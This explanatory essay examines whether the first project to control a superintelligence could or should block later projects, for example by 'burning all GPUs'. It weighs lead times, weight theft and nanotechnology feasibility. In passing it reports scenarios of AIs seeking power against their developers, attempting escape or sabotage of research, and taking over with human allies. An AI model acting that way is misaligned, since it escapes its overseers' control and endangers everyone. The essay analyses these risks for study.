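# Stopping Later Superintelligence Projects: Could the First One Block the Rest?

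## The argument that the first project should stop the others

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the first project to build a very powerful AI, if it can control that AI, should use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. The idea goes back to the early 2000s and took its present form between 2015 and 2022, mostly in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People who share his view of the danger disagree about it.

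The argument assumes that one project has an AI that can do scientific and engineering work beyond any human team, and that the AI does what the project tells it. Several other projects, some of them less careful, are months behind, or a year or two at most. Until they catch up, the first project can do things that nobody else can do or resist, and the argument is about how it should use that short time.

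### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do. A superintelligence far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers intend. A limited AI is built to carry out a single bounded task, such as designing a machine to a specification, and has no open-ended goals of its own.

The first project is the first company, government or coalition to have an AI powerful enough to stop others. Its lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when the next project does. A block is any action by the first project that prevents later projects from building such an AI.

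How soon others follow depends a good deal on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in this debate tend to call any AI chip a "GPU". Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a given amount of compute yields. As it rises, an equally capable model needs less compute, so a group that cannot afford a dangerous AI this year may be able to afford one later. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it without paying to train it.

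### From singleton to pivotal act

The oldest piece of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In *What is a Singleton?*, a note based on his 2002 remarks and printed in a journal in 2006, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone has come to follow. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's first example of such a problem was an arms race in dangerous weapons.

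He also saw disadvantages in a singleton. When a single state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it. He added that trying to create one by force, against opponents with real power, could be damaging and dangerous.

Bostrom comes close to the later argument in one sentence of the note, where he writes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) "could use its technological superiority to prevent other agencies from catching up". He was explaining how a singleton might arise and did not say that anyone ought to do this.

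Shulman (2011), writing from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), applied the argument to states. The first Soviet atomic test came four years after the first American one. Shulman reasoned that if AI progress became fast enough, a similar gap would let the leading power secure a monopoly on the technology and on military power, with much less money and many fewer deaths than it would have taken the United States to keep its monopoly on the bomb.

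Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called such a position a decisive strategic advantage. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He asked separately whether a project would get this advantage and whether it would use it to form a singleton.

A group can have a decisive advantage over its rivals without using it to stop them. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how a plan for international control collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western powers could outvote him. The United States did not then impose its will by force, and the Cold War followed. The bomb may not have given the United States a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader pointed out that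 the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. Still, the case illustrates one of Bostrom's reasons why people might hold back, which is that they seldom risk everything they own for an even chance of doubling it. He thought an AI acting for itself would lack many such restraints, and would therefore be more likely than a human group to use its advantage.

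Grace adds another reason why great capability may not lead to domination. Even if the copies of one AI together outperform all of humanity, no single party has the advantage when the developer has sold them to thousands of customers with different purposes. She thinks the circumstances will probably make it obvious whether to sell or to hoard, and that a lone inventor of writing would have done badly to keep it to themselves in order to seize power.

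Yudkowsky treated the forecast as a task. In 2015 he wrote about "pivotal" events for Arbital, a wiki that explained alignment and other subjects. The entry, *Pivotal act*, now defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The original wording also covered events that destroy the world. The usage narrowed in late 2021 because researchers kept finding that they had no precise term for actions that secure a good outcome.

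The entry uses a deck of cards to show why writers should not stretch the term "pivotal". Dealers keep turning over cards, most of which are ordinary AIs. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces bad. A voice assistant is an ordinary card, and the dealing goes on after it. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent changes nothing important, and one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is welcome but not pivotal. A card that changes the aces still in the deck from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues.

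So a pivotal act doesn't have to interfere with rival projects. One candidate Arbital lists is enhancing human intelligence well beyond today's best minds. Another is an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can work on alignment. They would complete a century of research in less than four days. The other projects would continue undisturbed, but the uploaded researchers would work much faster than they do. Arbital also lists preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, with the hope that this would be temporary and cause only acceptable damage.

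A pivotal act is not safer to attempt just because it leaves rivals alone. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky, suggested in their written conversation of 5 September 2021 that the pivotal act might be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that he would rather use a superintelligence to engineer tiny machines.

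In the same conversation he estimated that, at best, only a very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years. In his view, somebody had to act before that period ended to keep later actors from destroying the world.

His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes the argument in three numbered points. Point 4 is that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, he writes, five others will be able to. If every powerful actor holds back, that only delays the danger, unless hardware and software progress both halt across the whole Earth. Point 5 is that building a weak, harmless AI solves nothing, because it does not stop a later developer from building a dangerous one. His example of a later developer was Facebook AI Research, six months behind.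 Point 6 is that while few actors have AGI, they must align one strong enough to perform a "pivotal act" that prevents others from building an AI that destroys the world. He also claims that no weak AI could do this.

The essay's example of such an act is "burn all GPUs". Yudkowsky offers it as a "mild overestimate" of the power required and says that he does not advocate it. He also thinks that aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly difficult, because the machines would have to hunt down chips in an open and complicated world. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind, which he did not name, that would be easier to align but just as far outside what is politically acceptable. This makes his position hard to assess, because critics can work out what burning all GPUs would take, but he has already said that he would not do that.

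### Blocking and what resembles it

The first project would block the others if it destroyed every large cluster of GPUs and then prevented anyone from assembling a new one. A single strike on the chip factories would only delay the other projects, since the factories' owners would rebuild, and in the meantime better algorithms might make the surviving chips sufficient. Whether a delay amounts to a block depends on what the first project needs the time for. Six years is enough if the project has a sound plan to make the world safe in that time, but without such a plan the delay only postpones the problem.

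Outcompeting rivals leaves them free to continue but makes them irrelevant, for example if one company's AI earned so much that the company could buy most of the world's chips. In a note that Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this was unlikely.

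The first project might persuade the others to stop voluntarily by showing them its own AI deceiving its operators in a test. It could instead let them build what they like and defend against the harm, for instance by having trusted AIs repair the world's software before a hostile AI can exploit it. Only blocking permanently takes the choice away from the later projects, so the argument for it needs the most assumptions.

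### The seven premises

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky sets the argument out in quite this form, but it needs all of the following.

1. Unless someone stops it, some later project will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.
2. The first project has enough time to act before others catch up.
3. A technical means of stopping them exists.
4. The project can trust an AI able to use that means to do so as intended.
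5. Neither rival states nor the project's own government will prevent the action.
6. The project can hold the block in place for long enough.
7. No less dangerous route reaches the same end.

According to premises 2 to 6, the first project can carry out a block, and according to premises 1 and 7, it has good reason to. If each of the seven premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a 21 per cent chance. But the premises are not independent, and something that makes one more likely can make another less likely. With a more capable AI, a technical means is more likely to exist (premise 3), but it is harder to be sure that the AI will use it as intended (premise 4). A longer lead gives the project more time to act but also gives governments more time to notice. The project also faces political difficulties besides seizure or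 sabotage. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objects that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act already does harm, because it gives everyone else cause to fear the project.

### Will a later project cause a catastrophe?

The first argument for premise 1 is that the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of projects. If each later project has the same chance *r* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest, then the chance that at least one of *n* projects does so is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With twenty projects and a risk of 5 per cent each, the chance is 64 per cent. The first project's success does not by itself reduce this risk. Yudkowsky's point 4 is in effect a claim that *n* keeps growing, as weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI.

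AIs may also be able to cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. According to *AI could defeat all of us combined*, AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough if they outnumbered people, controlled more resources and coordinated against them. If so, a later project could do terrible damage without matching the first one's capabilities.

There are also reasons to expect some developers to be careless. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley". A developer collects the profit from deploying an AI, while much of the possible harm falls on other people. As the AI becomes better aligned, deployment becomes worth the risk for the developer while it is still too risky for society, so partial progress on safety can leave everyone worse off than none. The discussion in *Machines of faithful obedience* raises the same concern about partial success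 and suggests that, under pressure from a race, companies may deploy AIs they have already caught trying to escape or sabotage research.

Many of the players want to race, according to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejects the idea that the other projects secretly wish to stop.

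In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues against the obvious reply that the first project's AI, and other well-behaved AIs after it, could protect the world from the bad ones. He thinks they would fail in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve these problems. But forcible prevention is only one of the remedies he considers feasible. He also names defence on a massive scale and friendly AIs that humans could no longer correct, so someone could accept everything he says about the danger and still decline to block other projects.

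The arithmetic is also weak in assuming that *r* is constant, because developers learn from each other. If the first of the later projects carries a risk of 5 per cent and each project after it carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 10 per cent however many projects follow. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether methods for making AI safe spread faster than the ability to build it, and either could spread faster. A published alignment technique is as easy to copy as a published training technique, but developers have to want the alignment technique, and using it may slow them down.

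Early failures might speed up the learning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the first AIs to seek power against their developers' wishes may be no stronger than humanity, or weaker. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has a reason to make an attempt while its chances are still poor, and it may also overestimate those chances. People would then see attempts fail before one could succeed. This is plausible, but it helps only if the developers who see the failures change course, and Karnofsky's remark about players who want to race is a reason to doubt that all of them would.

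Karnofsky himself puts the odds that things go well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays as reckless as it is now, and adds that the risk is far higher than it should be. That is one informed person's judgement about AI as a whole, including accidents at the leading project. Premise 1 depends on the narrower chance that a later project causes a catastrophe even though the first one has succeeded in controlling its AI. Nobody has measured that chance, and the case on either side consists of argument and analogy. The evidence supports "may well", which is weaker than the "will" in premise 1.

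How much the weaker wording undermines the argument depends on how dangerous a block would be. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, *s* the chance that a block works, and *b* the chance that the attempt itself causes a catastrophe. If a failed attempt leaves the world unchanged, attempting a block lowers the total risk only when *b* is less than *sp* / (1 − (1 − *s*)*p*). For a block with an 80 per cent chance of working, *b* must be under about 44 per cent if *p* is 50 per cent, and under about 8 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent. Both limits assume that the only alternative is to do nothing, so any better alternative would lower them.

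Much of the disagreement over pivotal acts comes from this difference in *p*. Yudkowsky, who expects near-certain ruin otherwise, writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AI that performs a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. To someone who puts *p* at 10%, that risk is far worse than the one the AI is meant to remove.

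## How far ahead the first project would be

Premise 2 is that the first project can design the block, check the AI that will carry it out, build the equipment and act before the others catch up. Let *L* be the project's lead in months, *R* the months human researchers would need to do the research for the block, *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that research, and *B* the months of physical work, such as building machines and moving them into place. The premise holds if *R*/*s* + *B* < *L*.

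Nobody can estimate *R* and *B* without a design for the block, and Yudkowsky has not disclosed the act he prefers. He has given several figures for *L*. His range of three months to two years in Ngo and Yudkowsky assumed a best case in which people had already overcome many other social difficulties. Besides the five more actors within two years, *AGI Ruin* describes an open-source group catching up in a year and, at one point, gives "six months or three years". These figures are his judgement and are not derived from data. They range from three months to three years, a factor of twelve, so a plan that fits comfortably into three years could be hopeless if the lead is only three months.

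### Leads in 2025 and 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that no later model had led for as long, with OpenAI's o1 coming closest at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

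Those 17 changes include cases where a company overtook its own model. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another up to a top score of 174, first reached in November 2026. Over the 33 months since GPT-4 lost first place, a laboratory's lead lasted a little under three months on average.

The latest scores suggest that a lead can still open up. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-point lead over Argon is nearly seven months of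 progress at the usual pace. Google may be closer than that, because PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 displaced a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on a different index. A gap in points also measures progress rather than time, and the trailing developer may make that progress faster than the leader did.

A laboratory can also lead overall but trail in the field it needs most. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked Astra first on the index when the model came out, with a record 170 in mathematics, but gave it 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Software engineering is the skill that does most to speed up AI research, while blocking other projects might require biology or hardware design.

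Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. If scores rise 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be about seven months, not four, so the size of the lag depends on the measure. The lag is longer on cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

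Many of these open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It points to tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and to American developers making it harder to distill their models (train new models on their outputs). The nine-month figure is a projection, and nobody has yet measured a gap that large.

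The length of the lead depends on who is competing. An American company's nearest rival is another American company, weeks or a few months behind. If the United States government merged the American laboratories into one project, or halted all but one, the nearest rival would probably be Chinese and half a year or more behind. It would also have less hardware, since Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

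All these figures come from models that their developers let outsiders test. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers. A project planning a block would have reason to hide its best model, so its lead could be longer than any published figure, though its rivals could be hiding models too. Going by the published figures, Yudkowsky's three months is about right for a company today, and his two years is twice as long as even GPT-4's lead.

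### What faster research does to a short lead

A lead of a few months could still be enough for a project whose AI does research. If AI doubles the project's speed, it can do eight months' worth of ordinary research in a four-month lead. If AI makes it ten times as fast, it can do forty months' worth.

Faster research does not speed up physical work in proportion, because concrete still has to set and suppliers still have to deliver. If the first project has a four-month lead and the block needs three months of construction, one month is left for research. That month is worth two months of ordinary work at double speed, or ten months at ten times the speed. If construction takes four months or more, no speed-up in research is enough. JS Denain and Anson Ho, two researchers at Epoch AI, think that forecasters neglect the difficulty of physical construction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)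 summarises their complaint that predictions of nanotechnology and other futuristic machines often rest only on AI becoming more capable, with no serious analysis of how hard the machines are to build.

The figure of forty months also depends on the follower working at ordinary speed until it catches up. If the follower is four months of ordinary research behind and AI doubles its speed, it arrives after two months, by which time a leader working at ten times the usual speed has done twenty months of ordinary research. If both work at ten times the usual speed, the follower arrives in twelve days and the leader has done four months' worth, the same as if neither had used AI. In general, if *d* is the follower's distance in months of ordinary research, and *s* and *f* are the leader's and follower's speed-ups, the leader completes *sd*/*f* months of ordinary research before the follower arrives,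 so it gains only to the extent that it works faster than the follower.

A follower could speed up early by renting the leader's AI or copying published methods. It could also use its own models, if models a few months old are nearly as good at research as new ones.

The leader gets much further ahead if each advance in AI makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first generation of an AI takes twelve months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next. After 22.5 months, the leader has finished four generations, while a follower four months behind on the same path has finished two and barely started the third. The lead is still four months, but it has grown from a third of a generation to nearly two generations. If every generation took twelve months, the lead would stay at a third of a generation.

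People call this self-sustaining loop an intelligence explosion. It continues only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Otherwise each generation takes longer than the one before, and the loop dies out.

A takeoff, the passage from roughly human abilities to far greater ones, can be fast without a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. If progress were even over those three years, a four-month lead would amount to about nine percentage points of jobs, which is hardly enough to overpower a rival. In the following year, the same lead would cover a third of the way from human level to significantly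 superhuman.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, whereas one might expect it to curve upwards if a loop had started. That rate is more than double the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models that do not reason before answering, but the pace changed only once, when the first reasoning models arrived. Claude Fable 5.2 is above the trend from before Astra, which could be the start of a curve or one unusually good model. The index is also a weak test for a loop, because nobody knows whether a point near the top represents the same amount of research ability as a point lower down.

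Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers more direct evidence, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. It criticises a well-known chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The chart plots the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. People who extend the curve expect that next year AI will complete tasks that would take a person years. Naam finds that the length of real task that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extensions predicted. He attributes the difference to METR's test tasks, which a computer can mark as passed or failed, whereas real research is messier. He adds that METR knows about the gap and is working on better tests.

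Epoch AI's own tests are consistent with this. In MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and can spend weeks doing so. Epoch reported that the best model had scored 56 per cent by July 2026. That is impressive, but an existing program is an unusually clear target. In another Epoch test, models played a complicated board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from their mistakes, which researchers have to do constantly. In October, Mantell and Stewart described a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks taken from Epoch's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could not yet automate its jobs.

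This evidence has gaps, since Naam is arguing for a position and uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail and whose model now leads both indexes. AI can also speed up a laboratory considerably without finishing long tasks alone, if people steer and correct it. The results are compatible with a laboratory working twice as fast as it otherwise would, but they are hard to reconcile with the tenfold speed-up that turned four months into forty.

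### Whether a small lead gives enough power

A project with plenty of time could still fail because its AI is not far enough ahead to overcome what its rivals have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this objection to people who want the United States to race China for a decisive strategic advantage. They number levels of AI capability from 1 upward. Supporters of racing seem to imagine that an AI at some level *N* would let its owner dominate everyone at level *N* − 1. If progress is continuous, there may be no such level. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15 but give no decisive advantage over a rival at level 29.

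If each level takes two months of ordinary research, a four-month lead equals two levels. To get fifteen levels ahead within those four months, the leader would have to work seven and a half times as fast as usual while the follower did not speed up at all.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to doubt that one actor will get so far ahead. They cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries rarely turn such advances into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the right weapons, and robotics is progressing too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. They also cite Brundage and Werner, who argue that each further advance from more compute and data takes more resources than the last, so catching up is easier than pulling ahead. But they concede that AI might find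 better training algorithms, which could avoid these diminishing returns, and they leave the question open.

Blocking a rival might take less power than dominating it. A project that destroyed a rival's data centres would not have to govern the rival afterwards. But if the rival had nuclear weapons, the project would also have to prevent or survive retaliation, which would require nearly a decisive advantage.

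Historical examples don't settle how large the gap must be. In the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom's book, one reader gave the examples of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease had helped the conquerors and that large numbers of local people had joined them. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, answered that an AI trying to take over the world could find local allies too.

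Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead in technology could probably have taken over the world during or after the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he thought a project could keep one for several years by hoarding its discoveries.

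In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew this last step (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating up a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. But most ideas are public, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 a month. The lead is then three months. If public research speeds up until the follower gains 1,000 a month, even a lead of 400 ideas amounts to only twelve days. Kokotajlo concluded that for a project producing only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as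 stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

He still thinks that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up. If a takeoff lasted several years, he thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be far enough ahead to dominate. He also expects spying and leaks to speed up less than research, which would help a project that keeps its secrets. Christiano, who doubted that a company could gain a decisive advantage, told him that a major nation might.

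The correction weakens premise 2 more than it weakens the idea of dominance. To block its rivals, a project needs a large enough lead in ideas that they cannot resist, and enough lead time to finish the block. Hoarding can widen the lead in ideas, but the lead in time only holds steady even in Kokotajlo's most favourable case, and it shrinks when research is public. A project could therefore have far better AI than its rivals but only weeks to build anything with it.

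In a 2014 comment on Grace's summary, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource, he argued, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 per cent. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Surprise is now less likely, as the United States is already tightening its rules on who may rent AI chips.

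### Stolen weights

A follower can also skip the research by copying a model's trained parameters, called its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies cannot currently prevent a state from stealing their weights. They use a five-level security scale, on which a developer at level 5 can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Most observers place the AI companies at level 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than quick fixes over a few months. Their assessment rests on work from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have improved their security since.

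If this still holds, a project would have to be secure before it trained an AI worth stealing, because improving its security after pulling ahead would take longer than the lead would last.

Theft reduces *sd*/*f* in two ways. The follower's distance *d* shrinks to the progress the leader has made since the theft, and its speed-up *f* rises towards the leader's because it now has the same AI to do its research. The follower still needs chips to run the model and people who can improve it, although the stolen AI may supply some of the expertise. With 10 per cent of recent compute to America's 72 per cent, China could run about one copy of the model for every seven in America. A Chinese project with the stolen model would therefore still do research more slowly than an American one that could use most of its country's chips, but it would no longer be half a year behind.

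Distillation is easier than theft because it requires only ordinary access to the model. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and developers now also make copying harder by concealing the reasoning their models write out before answering. A project could prevent distillation by selling no access to its AI, but it would lose the income from sales. Kokotajlo lists this loss among the things that shorten a lead, because competitors who sell access can outspend a project that doesn't. A government could cover the loss, but a private company might not be able to afford it for long.

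AI is making break-ins cheaper. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Breaking into a browser is much easier than stealing the weights of a guarded model, and defenders have the same tools. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. But attackers can exploit each flaw until someone installs the fix, so the first project would have to patch its systems before a state could break in. A state that failed to steal the weights could still try sabotage.

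## Stopping rivals with nanotechnology or synthetic biology

Premise 3 is that a technical means of stopping later projects exists. Yudkowsky's most detailed example is molecular machines, too small to see, that would spread around the world and disable every GPU. Nobody has built anything like this, so the practical question is whether a superintelligence could develop them before the first project loses its lead.

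### From proteins to machines

*AGI Ruin* briefly describes how an AI could build nanotechnology. The AI designs proteins and orders them from a company that makes proteins to specification. Once mixed, the proteins assemble themselves into a sort of microscopic factory, which builds machines from something much stronger than protein. These machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on how a hostile AI could kill everyone, but a project that wanted to burn all GPUs could use the same method to build different machines.

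The route has four links, and each assumes something.

1. **Design.** The AI can design proteins that fold, fit together and move as intended, with few failed attempts.
2. **Supply.** A company will make the proteins, or the project can make them itself.
3. **First stage.** Soft proteins in water can form a device that builds precisely in a harder material.
4. **Final machines.** That device can build machines that copy themselves, survive outdoors, recognise GPUs and disable them.

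Supply is already an ordinary business. Design works well for simple proteins but much less well for moving parts. Nobody has demonstrated even a crude version of the first stage or the final machines, so the case for them rests on physics and comparison with living things.

### Drexler's factory and Smalley's objections

The physical argument comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and the chemist chooses conditions that favour the right product. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a device places a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on another molecule so that they react only there.

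Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) analyzes the physics of a desktop factory built on this principle. The smallest devices join molecular parts, and conveyors carry the results to successively larger devices until the product is big enough to hold. The product could be another factory. Drexler calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer, because molecules that should not react never meet. Shrinking the moving parts by a factor of a million would let them work a million times as often, so each kilogram of factory would produce a million times as much.

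Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a family of cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought that molecular assemblers were impossible. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley had argued that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and that the manipulators needed to control them all would not fit into the space (the "fat fingers" problem). Atoms would also stick to the manipulators (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler answered that his designs have no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a device only has to position the molecule. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

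Smalley then asked what enzymes could build. He wrote that they work in water and so cannot make anything unstable in water, which rules out silicon crystals, steel, copper and most of what modern technology needs. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took this as an admission that assemblers could use something like enzymes. If so, Smalley admitted very little, because he thought such an assembler could make hardly anything beyond "the meat and bone of biology". On chemistry without water, Drexler wrote that if a reaction gives the wrong product, one can change the positions, the reactants or the neighbouring atoms, or choose a different product. Smalley replied in his last letter that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he expected the reactions that work reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

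Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that nobody had proposed. Only experiments can show how long the list is, and neither of them could settle that in 2003. Smalley's point about water is also directly relevant to Yudkowsky's route, because its first stage consists of proteins in water and has to produce something that living things do not make.

Even if Drexler was right, his factory is far from a machine that seeks out computer chips. He told Smalley that it would contain no roaming, replicating robots. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it would need simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or acetylene, electricity and cooling. A machine running on sunlight and air would have to carry its own equivalent of everything the desktop factory gets from its building.

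### What experiments have achieved

The Nanofactory Collaboration was the most direct attempt to build Drexler's factory. A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2023), recounts its history in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the project in the early 2000s and chose to work with diamond and diamondoids, which are small, stiff carbon cages with the structure of diamond. They hoped to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

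Almost everything they published was theory. One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonds to the surface easily, but the tool then has to release it. Titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to the brick, gluing the brick to the wall and tearing your hand away. In the simulation, a germanium-tipped tool failed to leave the pair on the surface four times out of five, and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. A later paper claimed that a more advanced simulation succeeded every time with germanium, which titotal finds hard to believe. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless.

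Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental group. The group spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of the surface. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place, so the group switched to silicon. In 2023, Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, a very fine needle that researchers use to see and move atoms. Titotal guessed that at the current pace nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

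Two preprints from 2026 make that history look less bleak. Both come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. In the first, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual arrangement by standing the tools on a surface and lowering the workpiece towards them. Each tool is a molecule made of a diamondoid cage with three legs below and a pair of carbon atoms on top. The operators remove two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on a flat silicon chip, lower the chip towards one of the molecules in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, and then pull it away. If this works, the bond beneath the carbon pair breaks and the pair stays on the chip.

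Transferring a pair of carbon atoms succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts. The team placed nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X, and attached a second pair to one already in place to make a chain of four atoms. Another sequence uses four transfers to build two such chains side by side. The success rates of the four steps were 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so someone starting from nothing and unable to repair mistakes would complete the eight-atom pattern about 70 per cent of the time.

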